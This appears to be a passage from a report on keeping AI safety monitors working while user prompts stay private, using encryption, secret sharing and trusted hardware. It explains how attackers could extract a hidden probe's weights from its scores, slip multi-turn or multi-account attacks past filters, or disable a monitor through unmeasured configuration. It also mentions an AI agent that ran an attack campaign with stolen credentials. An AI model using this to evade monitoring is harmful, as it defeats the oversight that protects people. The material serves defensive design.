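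Min and colleagues tested three filters with Llama-3-8B on 2,215 attempts to get around the model's safety training. JBShield uses activations much as a probe does. It compares the activations of the prompt's last token with two directions, one for harmful content and one for attempts to bypass refusals. GradSafe examines gradients, and Llama Guard is a separate language model that takes the encrypted prompt as input.

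| Filter | Attacks let through | Attacks that drew a harmful answer | Ordinary prompts refused | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 11.0% | 0% | None |
| JBShield | 77.0% | 11.0% | 0.06% | About 5 GiB |
| GradSafe | 62.3% | 10.8% | 0.17% | About 110 GiB |
| Llama Guard | 38.7% | 7.1% | 1.83% | About 140 GiB |

JBShield added little overhead but was useless here. It blocked 23% of the attacks, but the model would have refused those anyway. Encryption did not cause this failure, since the encrypted filters made the same decision as the unencrypted versions in 99.7% of cases. A better probe would also add little overhead. Llama Guard helped more but needs extra memory. Running it in the same ciphertexts as the model avoids this but halves the number of requests the server can handle at once. None of the filters delayed the answer, because each ran on a second processor and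 finished while the model was still generating text.

All three failed against attacks spread over several turns of conversation, letting through at least 98.5% of them. After refusing a request, an ordinary provider could look for other suspicious requests from the same account. Nobody can do that with this system, because the server cannot detect its own refusals. An attacker can therefore keep trying without building up a record of refusals. The filter suits a provider that only wants to avoid giving harmful answers. Finding and suspending attackers would also require some way to read the filter's decisions.

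### Splitting the key

One way to give an overseer the score is threshold decryption, which splits the secret key so that nobody can decrypt anything alone.

Suppose the user and an overseer split the key s = 5 into 2 and 3. The server holds the encrypted score (88, 3). The user multiplies the second part by 2 and sends the overseer 6. The overseer multiplies it by 3 and gets 9. The overseer then adds the pieces:

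88 + 6 + 9 = 103, or 2 modulo 101

To decrypt the model's answer, the overseer instead sends its piece to the user, who adds their own and reads the answer, while the overseer learns nothing. The overseer can refuse to help decrypt the answer until it has received the user's piece for the score. In this simplified version, a piece reveals part of the key, since 6 divided by 3 is 2, so real protocols add noise to each piece.

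A dishonest user can still send the wrong piece. Sending 4 instead of 6 would change the score from 2 to 0. One option is to require the user to prove that the piece is correct, which adds complexity. Another is for two independent organisations to hold the key instead of the user, but they could then read every prompt if they worked together.

The key holders also need to know what they are decrypting. The ciphertext for an activation, (69, 7), looks no different from the ciphertext for a score, (88, 3), so a dishonest server could submit part of the prompt and call it a score. To rule this out, the key holders must either get a proof that the ciphertext came from the probe or repeat the computation themselves.

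Open-source libraries such as Lattigo and OpenFHE support split keys, but no published system appears to use them to release a safety score from an encrypted language model.

### Keys that reveal only a score

In functional encryption, the key limits what its holder can learn. *SoK* (2022), a survey of its uses in machine learning, describes an authority that holds a master key and issues keys for particular functions. Someone with the key for the probe w can compute w·h from the encrypted activations h, but learns nothing else about h.

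The simplified scheme needs only a small change. Give each activation its own secret key, here 5 and 9, and use the same random number, 7, for both. The activations (3, 1) become 69 and 39, because 1 − 7×9 = −62, which is 39 modulo 101. For the probe (1, −1), the authority issues the key 5 − 9 = −4. The overseer computes:

(69 − 39) + 7×(−4) = 2

The overseer has the score but cannot decrypt either activation, because −4 does not reveal 5 or 9.

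*Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (2021) recommends functional encryption when the party doing the computation has to act on the result, as a spam filter does. But it reports that efficient versions exist only for a few kinds of function, such as weighted sums and quadratic functions. Weighted sums are enough for a linear probe. One of the systems the paper describes is a handwritten-digit classifier with one hidden layer.

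*Privacy-Preserving Spam Filtering using Functional Encryption* (2020) shows that a larger classifier can leak information about an encrypted email. The classifier's first layer runs on the encrypted email and reveals 20 numbers, which an ordinary network then classifies. When the researchers trained a second network on those 20 numbers, it predicted with over 90% accuracy whether particular words were in the email. A single score reveals less, but a monitor that needs several intermediate numbers may reveal far more than its final decision.

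With a language model, it is hard to produce h in the right form. If a server runs the model under CKKS, the activations are encrypted under CKKS too, and a functional key does not work on them. The client could compute the first layers itself, as in split inference, and encrypt their output for the overseer, but it could also encrypt false activations. Functional encryption powerful enough to run the whole model would avoid this problem, but no efficient scheme can do that.

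Program obfuscation hides a program's internal workings while letting anyone run it. In principle, a provider could receive an obfuscated program that contains the user's key but decrypts only genuine probe scores, so the provider could read those scores without obtaining the key. In July 2026, Vitalik estimated in *Obfuscation (Part II)* that mainstream methods would take longer to run than the lifetime of the universe. A newer method, diamond iO, is much faster but still infeasible, and its security rests on less tested assumptions.

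### Opening only the score with secret sharing

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) divides the data among two or more machines, usually by secret sharing, in which the client splits every number into random pieces and gives each machine one piece. The machines compute on their pieces and combine only the final results.

In this example, the arithmetic is modulo 11 and the activations are h = (3, 1). The client splits 3 into 7 and 7, which add up to 14, or 3 modulo 11. It splits 1 into 4 and 8, which add up to 12, or 1 modulo 11. Machine A receives (7, 4) and machine B receives (7, 8). Neither pair alone gives any information about h, because every possible value of h is equally consistent with it.

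Both machines apply the probe (1, −1):

- Machine A: 7 − 4 = 3
- Machine B: 7 − 8 = −1, which is 10 modulo 11
- Together: 3 + 10 = 13, which is 2 modulo 11

The machines can send 3 and 10 to an overseer, who learns the score and nothing else about the activations. The overseer doesn't need a key from the user. Negative scores require a convention, such as reading 6 to 10 as −5 to −1. Real systems use a much larger modulus.

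If the overseer should learn only whether the score is above a threshold of 1, the machines need a further protocol for the comparison, because machine A's piece, 3, is consistent with any score, and so is machine B's. Jandali, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recommend garbled circuits for such steps in *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications*. One machine encrypts a small logic circuit, and the other evaluates it without seeing the values inside. The result can be a single yes or no. One comparison per request would add very little overhead, because the model already needs a huge number of non-linear steps.

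Multiplying two secret numbers also requires communication. To multiply x by y, the machines use random numbers a and b and their product c, which they have already split between them. They reveal only x − a and y − b, then calculate:

xy = c + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b)

The machines hold every term either in full or in pieces, so each can compute its part of the answer. Attention multiplies activations by activations, so running a language model requires this exchange many times. A provider that wants to hide its probe from the other machine can also split w and compute the score the same way.

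Researchers have built MPC systems that can run a language model, but without the monitor. Fan and colleagues cite PUMA, which ran a Llama model with seven billion parameters. They identify constant communication between the machines as the main overhead of such systems. Jandali and colleagues report large speed gains, mostly for image networks. COINN, for example, was 4.7 to 14.4 times as fast as the best earlier system on equivalent networks, and was the first to run image networks of more than 100 layers in this way.

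MPC keeps data private only if the machines don't pool their pieces. If one company controlled both machines, it could add 7 and 7 and read the first activation. If the user runs one of the machines, the provider cannot read the data on its own, but a dishonest user can change the score. For example, reporting 1 instead of 3 turns the score of 2 into 0. Some protocols attach a check value to each piece to catch such changes, which takes extra computation. For misuse monitoring, it may be better to have an independent company run the second machine, provided users believe it is independent.

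### Proving that a prompt passed a filter

In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A user could run the provider's filter on their own device, encrypt the prompt, and prove that the ciphertext contains a prompt the filter accepts. The server would refuse any request without a valid proof. It would not have to read a score, because a user could not produce a valid proof for a prompt the filter rejects.

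A similar proof could close a gap in Min and colleagues' system. They assume that a malicious user chooses harmful prompts but otherwise follows the protocol. Llama Guard needs the prompt in its own format, so the server works with two encrypted versions of the prompt. A user who prepares both could encrypt a harmful prompt for the model and a harmless one for Llama Guard. A proof that the two versions contain the same text would prevent this.

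In most existing proof systems for language models, the provider proves that it ran the right model. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) lists two such systems, zkLLM and zkGPT. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design for commercial services in which the provider keeps its weights and hidden instructions secret and produces the proofs in the background. An honest provider should fail to produce a proof for at most about one response in a million. These systems would address Belfort's lack of a guarantee that the computation was done correctly. The reverse, in which a user proves that a prompt passed a safety filter, still exists only as a design.

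It would also have a weakness as a defence against misuse, because the user must have a copy of the filter to run it, so an attacker can privately test thousands of wordings and send only one that passes. The filter would probably have to read text, because a probe needs activations, which the user cannot compute without part of the model. A proof that a prompt looks harmless also does not cover the answer, which the model has not yet written.

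### What repeated queries reveal

A hidden probe can leak too if users see its scores. Suppose a user knows that the activations (3, 1) score 2 and that (1, 2) scores −1, and that the bias is zero. Two equations are enough to find the weights:

3w₁ + w₂ = 2  
w₁ + 2w₂ = −1

The solution is the probe (1, −1). Anyone can compute the activations of a model with public weights, such as Llama-3-8B. That model has 4,096 activations per token, so an attacker could recover all of the probe's weights and its bias from 4,097 suitable scores, or from slightly more scores if they contain small errors. The attacker could then look for harmful prompts that score low without sending any of them to the provider.

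A provider can slow this down by returning only an answer or a refusal, as Min and colleagues do. An attacker still learns from each refusal which side of the threshold a prompt falls on, and with enough examples can train a copy of the filter.

Releasing scores to an overseer puts the user's text at risk, just as saving them does. For example, a probe of (1, 0) outputs the first activation. With secret sharing or split keys, the people who control the other share should therefore check each probe and limit how many scores they release.

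Functional keys need even stricter limits, because their holders can combine them. *OnePath* (2024) describes a scheme in which each key is a weighted sum of the master keys. In the example above, the key for the probe (1, −1) was −4. If the authority also issues a key for (1, 1), it is 5 + 9 = 14. Adding the two gives 10, twice the secret key for the first activation, so the overseer can decrypt both activations. A key also works on every ciphertext made under the same master keys, including old ones the overseer has stored. An authority that issues a key for a new probe every month would eventually reveal the text of past conversations, unless it also changed the master keys.

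## Sealed hardware: private from the provider, readable by approved code

A trusted execution environment (TEE) avoids the slowness of encrypted computation by decrypting the prompt in memory designed to keep the machine's operator from reading it. The model then runs on plaintext at close to normal speed. A probe or text filter can use the same plaintext if the provider builds it into the program that users approve. The provider can no longer inspect anything it didn't plan for, such as one strange conversation or how a new probe would have scored last month's traffic.

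### From key exchange to encrypted reply

Recent server processors from Intel and AMD can encrypt the memory of a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The owner of the physical machine can normally read everything in a virtual machine's memory. In a TEE, as Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains, the processor keeps the encryption keys to itself, so the owner sees only ciphertext. (Cohere is a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses.)

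Early TEEs had little memory and needed specially written software. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* notes that the newer confidential virtual machines are designed to work like ordinary ones. A provider should therefore be able to install its existing monitors in one without rewriting them.

Language models also need graphics processors (GPUs), whose memory holds the activations. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode that extends the protection to this memory. Biderman, Narayan and Ré, in *Mind the Trust Gap*, combined the two kinds of hardware in a prototype chat service. If the lawyer from the first example used it to summarise the merger agreement, the request would go through five steps:

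1. Key exchange. The laptop creates new keys for the conversation and agrees on a shared secret with the program inside the TEE.
2. Attestation. The processor and the GPU prove, with keys that their manufacturers built in, that they are genuine and in confidential mode. The proof includes a measurement, which is a short fingerprint computed from the virtual machine's software. The laptop compares it with the published fingerprint and sends nothing if they differ.
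3. Encrypted request. The laptop encrypts the agreement and numbers the message, so that nobody can record it and send it again later.
4. Inference. The program in the TEE decrypts the agreement, cuts it into tokens and passes them to the GPU over an encrypted link. The GPU runs the model on plaintext in its protected memory.
5. Encrypted reply. The program encrypts the summary before it leaves the TEE, and the laptop decrypts it.

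The client must also make sure that the key it encrypts with belongs to the TEE it checked. Otherwise, a dishonest operator could show it a genuine certificate from a real TEE but supply a different key. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), describes a simple solution in which the hardware signs the TEE's public key as part of the certificate.

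A valid certificate identifies the program but doesn't show that the program is safe. If the approved program sent a copy of every prompt to the provider, its measurement would still match. Someone has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the measured program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build for this, so that anyone who compiles the source gets an identical result. Without one, whoever compiles the program could add something that isn't in the source.

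Users must still trust the chip manufacturers. Biderman and colleagues acknowledge this, and their demonstration also required trust in Microsoft's cloud service Azure, because it ran Azure's closed-source virtual machine code. Cohere's *Security Model* acknowledges that some low-level firmware in the company's product is also closed to outside inspection. Attestation can confirm which version of that firmware is running, but customers can't check what the firmware does.

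### How much speed a TEE costs

The GPU does its arithmetic at full speed in confidential mode. Most of the delay comes from encrypting the data and instructions that pass between the GPU and the main processor. A small model finishes each step quickly, so it spends a larger share of its time on these transfers. Biderman and colleagues measured the effect on an Nvidia H100 with batches of 1 to 128 requests.

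| Test | Cost of using the TEE |
|---|---|
| 3-billion-parameter model, 4–16 requests together | About 28.5% slower |
| 8-billion-parameter model, 4–16 requests together | About 4.6% slower |
| 3-billion-parameter model, average over all batch sizes | 22% fewer requests per second |
| 32-billion-parameter model, average over all batch sizes | 0.3% fewer requests per second |
| 32-billion-parameter model, prompts of about 8,000 tokens | Just under 1% more delay |

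Checking the certificates added another two to six seconds at the start of each chat. Encrypting the messages themselves took only milliseconds.

The overhead grew considerably for batches of 32 or more requests. Biderman and colleagues consider batches of that size untypical of interactive chat, but a busy service may still use them. Alfano and colleagues, for example, tested their cyber-misuse probe with 64 simultaneous users. The results from a single H100 also may not apply to the largest models, which run across many GPUs that have to exchange data.

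Biderman and colleagues did not include a safety monitor in these tests. A linear probe needs very little arithmetic, but starting it separately for every token would send extra instructions over the encrypted link. The provider could avoid most of this traffic by collecting the scores on the GPU and sending one result at the end, but then the monitor couldn't stop an answer halfway through.

### A probe inside the TEE

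Inside a TEE, the approved program can read the activations, compute a probe's score and send the provider a single message, such as "possible cyberattack". The prompt, the activations and the exact score stay inside.

TEEs meet more of a monitor's five needs than split inference or encrypted computation, without giving the provider the text.

| Requirement | Inside a TEE |
|---|---|
| Plaintext activations | Met, but only for the approved program |
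| Same coordinates as in training | Met, because the provider's model runs unchanged |
| Fresh data for calibration | Fails, unless customers share examples or the program releases statistics |
| Memory across requests | Met only if the approved program keeps scores and links them |
| Someone who may act on a flag | Automatic blocking works, but a human reviewer at the provider cannot read the conversation |

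More complicated monitors also work inside a TEE. Hollinsworth and colleagues' deception monitor adds a question to the conversation and runs the model again, which the approved program can do because it has both the model and the text. A second language model can read the user's request, the written reasoning and the tool calls if the TEE has enough memory for it. A program in a TEE can also block a harmful answer and report the block to the provider, whereas the encrypted filter that Min and colleagues built could only block the answer.

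A provider would usually want to keep its probe secret from attackers, but the program in a TEE can't contain the secret in its own code, because outsiders need to inspect that code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic face the same problem with the model's weights. Their design stores the weights encrypted, and a key management service releases the decryption key only to a TEE with a valid certificate. The provider could deliver the probe's weights in the same way. Users could then see from the code that some probe was running, but not what it looked for. Signed monitoring plans try to solve this problem.

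A developer can also use the release of keys to control monitoring on other companies' machines. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes arrangements in which the parties agree on the measured program, its network connections, its logging rules and the conditions for releasing the model's key. If a bank wanted to run a developer's model in its own data centre, the developer could refuse to release the key to any program that lacked the monitor, and the logging rules could allow only safety alerts to leave. If the bank removed the monitor, the measurement would change and the model would no longer load.

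Pattern Labs and Anthropic's principles allow the program to use decrypted weights and inputs only for what is "absolutely required for inference". Read strictly, this rule excludes a safety monitor, since a model can answer without one. A provider that wants monitoring would have to declare it as an additional purpose and persuade customers to accept it.

### Losing the chance to look around

On an ordinary server, engineers can attach a debugger, turn on detailed logs or copy a puzzling conversation for a colleague. A TEE disables breakpoints, execution traces and performance counters, because anyone who could use them could also read the data. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* advises that operators need information about health, capacity and failures, but not prompts, responses or "decrypted intermediate data", which includes activations.

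Sealed hardware hinders human review most. Both stages of Anthropic's filter, the probe and the text classifier, could run inside a TEE. Suppose the classifier flags a university's request about dangerous chemistry. A reviewer at an ordinary provider can read the conversation and perhaps see that it comes from a course on laboratory safety, but a reviewer at a sealed service has only the alert and the customer's account of what happened.

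Investigating the model's behaviour poses the same difficulty. If a model misbehaved only in sealed customer deployments, its provider would depend on those customers to notice the failures and supply the records. Customers would often have a good reason to help, because the model failed them, but they might be unable to share records from a confidential project.

The operator of a sealed service that stores no text can't test new probes on past traffic, just as a provider that keeps only scores can't. If it learns of a new kind of cyberattack in March, it has to train a probe on examples it invents or borrows, and it can't find out whether anyone used the technique in February.

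Putting the new probe into service takes longer too. Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* explains that any change to the software, the model or the configuration changes the measurements, which Cohere must then register as approved. If a probe's threshold is part of the measured configuration, even a small correction to it needs a new release. The provider could load the probe's weights and threshold separately, which is faster, but then the certificate would not show changes to the monitoring.

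Approved code can restore some of the lost information by releasing statistics. Suppose it reports that a probe flagged 190 of the last 1,000 conversations. The provider should suspect a bad threshold, because Alfano and colleagues' probe wrongly flagged about 19% of one harmless set. But a wave of attacks could produce the same count. A slower, more accurate classifier in the TEE could then check the 190 conversations and report only how many it also flagged. If it flagged three, the probe's threshold is probably wrong. This works only if the provider included the second classifier in advance and that classifier is reliable on this kind of traffic.

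In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the team that builds private infrastructure at OpenAI, argues that encryption and attestation can support strong safeguards without making routine human access the default. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the difficulties, and calls the subject an open area of exploration.

### What different designs let out

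Several companies already offer sealed inference to consumers. Apple sends demanding tasks from its devices to Private Cloud Compute, and Meta has a similar system for AI features in WhatsApp, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. Confer, a chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, founder of the messaging app Signal, also runs its models in TEEs. Products for businesses are newer, and some of their designers have given safety monitoring much more attention than others.

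Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper, which Anthropic published in June 2025 as part of its work on trusted virtual machines, describes no safety monitor. In its reference design, the TEE connects to the outside through a single channel, which carries encrypted prompts and answers, encrypted weights and requests for keys. The paper covers preventing model theft as much as protecting user privacy. It cites a RAND report on securing weights that strongly recommends confidential computing for models with dangerous capabilities. Developers who worry about misuse therefore have a safety reason to adopt sealed hardware, even though it makes human review harder.

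Cohere made an encrypted version of its Model Vault service available in September 2026. According to Cohere, outsiders can still see the name of the model a customer uses, the timing and size of requests, and performance figures such as delay and throughput. There is no support or debugging route into the TEE. Cohere doesn't mention a safety monitor in its FAQ or security model, and it doesn't list safety alerts among the things outsiders can see. Customers can still monitor their own staff, because Cohere's client software encrypts requests and decrypts answers on the customer's side. A law firm's security team, for example, could read the text there but wouldn't have the activations.

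Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, found it unclear whether customers could verify the service on every request or only when it starts. But according to Cohere's FAQ, the client checks the TEE before sending data, and every response comes with a certificate that the customer can keep for a later audit. The automatic check compares the software with the measurements that Cohere's build process has registered. It will therefore detect a program substituted by an outsider, but it will accept a harmful one that went through the approved process. Customers are protected against that only if somebody examines each new version. Kerner reports that Cohere plans to publish the full serving software, which would let independent auditors do so.

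OpenAI has given more attention to monitoring in its Private Inference, although the system is at an earlier stage. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on November 25, 2026, that the company was testing it with a small group of customers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, describes it as an alpha release that processes prompts and responses in attested confidential environments, with no date for general availability. OpenAI offers it alongside Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse and passes OpenAI only limited safety signals. Faisal does not state whether this monitor runs in the same TEE as the model. If it runs elsewhere, it could use probes only if the TEE sent it activations, and would otherwise have to work from the text.

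Some smaller companies sell sealed inference mainly for its privacy. One of them, Phala, advertises in *Private Inference* that it keeps no logs, and its encrypted models include a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash labelled "Uncensored". Hardware that could ensure a monitor is running can also ensure that none is, so any user, including an attacker, can inspect the approved program and confirm that nobody is monitoring them.

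### Physical attacks

Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the risks of sealed inference into two groups, systemic and introduced. Systemic risks come from flaws in the components, such as the chips and the cryptography. Introduced risks come from how a company assembles and configures them.

The physical attacks that researchers published in 2025 exploited a weakness in the design of some TEEs. These TEEs encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone who can observe the memory hardware can recognise when a value repeats, and may be able to work out what it is. The encryption schemes in the previous section avoid this by adding fresh random numbers to each encryption, but doing so for all of a server's memory would take extra space and time.

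These attacks require physical access to the machine, so they matter most when the user wants protection from the data centre's owner. A large data centre's guards and cameras may satisfy some cloud customers, but a user can't rely on guards to keep out the owner who employs them. Cohere lists attacks that need deep physical access among the risks its product does not fully remove.

One response is to verify where a TEE is, since an ordinary certificate identifies the chip and the software but not the building. After an attack on servers with DDR5 memory, Phala proposed Proof-of-Cloud, a scheme to detect compromised or moved hardware and withdraw trust from it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes it as a witness-based approach, developed because cloud companies don't always vouch for their own machines. The article found that Google Cloud's certificates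 carried no real endorsement from Google for the Intel and AMD technologies that protect virtual machines. Proof-of-Cloud makes it harder for a stranger to take a server home and attack it, but it doesn't protect users from the cloud company.

### Faults in software and configuration

Most known failures in working services have come from flaws introduced in building them. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems in Meta's system, including eight that could have let attackers bypass its privacy protections. In one, the system read some configuration files after the hardware had taken its measurement. A malicious Meta employee could have used those files to change what the system ran without changing the certificate.

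The same kind of mistake could compromise a safety monitor. If the monitor's threshold were stored in an unmeasured file, an insider could switch the monitor off without any user or auditor noticing, or set it to flag everyone. If the file also controlled what alerts contained, the insider might be able to include the user's prompt in them. The measurement therefore needs to include the monitor's settings as well as its code.

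Phala had two security incidents in 2026. In the first, which began on May 31, an attacker used a flaw in Phala's management software to change customers' virtual machines. Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) warns that the attacker may have obtained secrets that the machines had decrypted. The attack lasted about a day, and a customer reported it to Phala before Phala's own monitoring detected anything.

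The second became known in November. The security researcher HD Moore had planted fake secrets in prompts to many AI providers and watched for attempts to use them. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports that OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to providers, afterwards disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala. Phala had been receiving 40 to 75 billion tokens a day through OpenRouter, and received none after November 11.

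The weak point was the breached server's configuration, not the hardware encryption. The server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers, so the TEE was not protecting users' prompts. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar problems with Phala's production traffic. The attacker also had to break into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. Dashboards are useful to attackers because they collect information from many machines in one place. A dashboard for safety alerts would be useful to them for the same reason, which is a reason to put as little as possible in each alert.

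Between November 6 and 8, an attacker ran malicious code inside the TEE of NEAR AI, another provider of sealed inference. The attacker exploited two flaws. SGLang, the open-source software NEAR AI used to serve models, had an administrative function with no password, and NEAR AI's own software let an outside request reach it. Miller thinks the TEE worked as intended. Attestation correctly identified the approved program, but that program was vulnerable.

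NEAR AI's case is also a reason to be careful about adding monitors. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise keeping third-party software in a TEE to a minimum, because any flaw in it may expose everything inside. A safety monitor adds more code that handles untrusted text and another way for data to leave the TEE. A linear probe adds very little of either, but a text classifier is a second language model with its own supporting software, so it is harder to check.

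### Who checks the approved code

With attestation, users must place much of their trust in whoever reads the code. Meta hired professionals to examine WhatsApp's system, but Miller reports that the smaller providers have relied mostly on volunteers. The one professional audit Miller knows of was done in 2025 and covered dstack, software that NEAR AI and Phala both build on. None of the private inference providers Miller knows of has a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws in this software.

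One volunteer reviewer, teemoon, a company that makes an app for NEAR AI's service, has published a review of every version of NEAR AI's software since July 2026, dozens in all. It pointed out the missing password in August, and in September it warned that only NEAR AI's own software kept outsiders from reaching the unprotected functions. But it missed the two flaws that the attacker combined in November.

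A similar thing happened with Venice, a company that resells sealed inference from other providers. A researcher known as KTibow found that the key for encrypting answers passed through Venice's servers without protection. An insider there could have substituted another key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March, including one by Miller, had missed the problem.

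Automated checks can do part of this work. *Is private inference real yet?* is a public registry that verifies providers' certificates every day and scores them on eight kinds of protection. People still have to judge questions such as whether the code has a back door and who controls upgrades. A safety monitor raises the same questions because, from the outside, an authorised monitor looks much like a back door. Both read the user's plaintext and send something to the provider. A reviewer has to establish exactly what gets sent, and do so again each time the provider changes the monitor. If a provider updated its probes every week to keep up with attackers, reviewers would have to check them every week.

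## Detecting misuse across many requests without the provider reading them

A monitor that judges one request at a time misses attacks whose individual steps look harmless. Catching these attacks requires a record that spans requests, but under zero data retention (ZDR) the provider promises to keep no text. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both announced systems that can leave the text with the business customer and let only software search it. These systems allow banks and law firms to use the most capable models without letting the provider's staff read their text. The customer's own staff then have to sort real attacks from false alarms, which works badly if the customer is the attacker.

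### Seven slightly suspicious requests

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described to reporters a typical case in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Neither question would justify an alarm alone, because network engineers ask such questions every day. OpenAI thinks it might recognise a cyberattack by considering them together, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*.

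Suppose that requests like these are three times as common among attackers as among innocent users. Each one then makes misuse about three times likelier. The monitor raises an alarm when the combined evidence reaches a factor of 1,000. One request gives 3. If the requests are independent pieces of evidence, their factors multiply, so seven give:

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3⁷ = 2,187

Six requests give only 729, so the alarm sounds at the seventh. A monitor that starts afresh with every request never gets past 3.

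If one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 2,187 raises the chance that a flagged account is an attacker's to only about 2%. That is a good reason to look more closely at the account, but not to suspend it.

The requests are unlikely to be independent. An engineer who asks one question about remote access will probably ask more, so the later questions are weaker evidence of intent than the first. If the first request multiplies the odds of misuse by 3 and each of the other six by 1.5, the combined factor is only about 34, compared with about 2,200 if all seven multiplied the odds by 3. A combination of requests can also be stronger evidence than the same requests considered separately. An innocent user may rarely ask about one company's weak point, its remote access and its security tools together, even though each question is common.

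The main reason to keep text as well as scores is that requests can look innocent separately but be harmful in combination. Anthropic keeps classifier results under zero data retention (ZDR), so it could multiply seven saved scores of 3 without the prompts. But if every request looks entirely innocent, each score is 1 and the product is also 1, which gives no sign of misuse. In best-of-N jailbreaking, the evidence is that hundreds of prompts are near copies of one another, which separate scores may not record.

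Attackers can also use several accounts. Seven accounts that send one request each stay at 3 unless the monitor links them. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) mentions a real operation against about 50 organisations, in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Monitoring a single agent's session would have covered only part of that attack.

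### Retention and the customers who refused it

Anthropic first responded by requiring 30-day retention of prompts and answers for its Mythos-class models, the most capable it offers. The class includes Claude Fable 5, which shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5 but has extra safeguards against cyber and biological misuse. The rule took effect on June 9, 2026. It changed nothing for consumers, because Anthropic already kept their conversations, but it affected organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), including those that used Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

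Anthropic has since reworded the limits on its own access. In the original version, *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, employees could see a conversation only if it was flagged for "potential serious harm" or the customer asked in writing, and their tools prevented copying. The current version gives a flag for "potential harm" as one example of when review can occur, and no longer mentions the tools. The exception to deletion after 30 days used to cover conversations in a safety investigation, and now covers those that the automated systems have flagged. Anthropic's practice may not have changed, but customers that rely on such rules have to keep checking them for changes.

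Many customers would not accept retention under either wording. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that customers generally understood the safety argument but found the policy hard to work with. A business that lets a new company hold its data may have to notify all its own customers and update contracts. Some material, such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports, comes with strict rules about who may see it. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models. For the lawyer with the merger agreement, even a careful reviewer at Anthropic would be one more outsider reading a client's secrets.

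In a risk report in August, Anthropic predicted that its retention policy would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. It nevertheless called retention essential for detecting sophisticated attacks that span several requests.

OpenAI did not follow Anthropic. On August 19, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing and promised that eligible customers could keep zero data retention. OpenAI agreed with Anthropic about the danger and listed patterns that checks on single requests miss, including repeated probing of safeguards, coordination between accounts, and threats disguised as routine research. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, The Wall Street Journal saw the preview as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers, and early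 testers reportedly included Microsoft and Databricks.

The next day, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic posted that the company had been working with more than 100 customers on monitoring inside infrastructure the customers own, according to The Stack, a technology news site. Anthropic announced the result, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on September 1, after consulting customers that included every American bank regulators class as globally important. The same day, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Both companies were therefore trying to sell models they considered dangerous, and the customers they were selling to would not let them keep the text.

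EFS was not ready in September, so Anthropic gave eligible customers ordinary ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in the meantime. This exempted them for some months from the retention Anthropic had just called essential. On Amazon's cloud service the exemption runs until December 31, 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. These customers are mostly large, known companies, which makes them less likely to misuse the models deliberately, but their credentials are no less likely to be stolen, and Anthropic says stolen credentials are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic.

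The public beta of EFS followed in November. On November 23, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

### What the software reads and what people receive

The two systems are similar in outline. The largest difference is who learns about a suspected attack.

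| | Anthropic's EFS | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text stays | The customer's own cloud account, if it chooses this | The customer's infrastructure under ZDR; OpenAI is also developing an option on its own servers |
| Who holds the keys | The customer, if it chooses this | The customer, including for text on OpenAI's servers |
| What the software reads | A rolling window of prompts and answers | Prompts and answers from related interactions |
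| What the customer receives | A "Safety Case" without prompts or answers | The full alert |
| What the provider's staff receive | No text; Anthropic says flags go directly to the customer | The alert's category and severity |
| How a customer can appeal | The September announcement describes no procedure | It can send OpenAI relevant text from its own records |
| Who is left out | Consumer plans | Consumer plans |

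In EFS, customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are three separate options, so choosing only the first may not exclude human review. If a company chooses all three, software searches its traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. The customer's security team can fetch each Safety Case from its cloud storage or load it into the software it already uses for security alerts. Because a Safety Case contains no text, the team has to look up the conversation in its own records.

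An OpenAI customer would see a more detailed alert than OpenAI, which would see something like "cyberattack, high severity". OpenAI uses this signal to decide whether it needs to act against the account.

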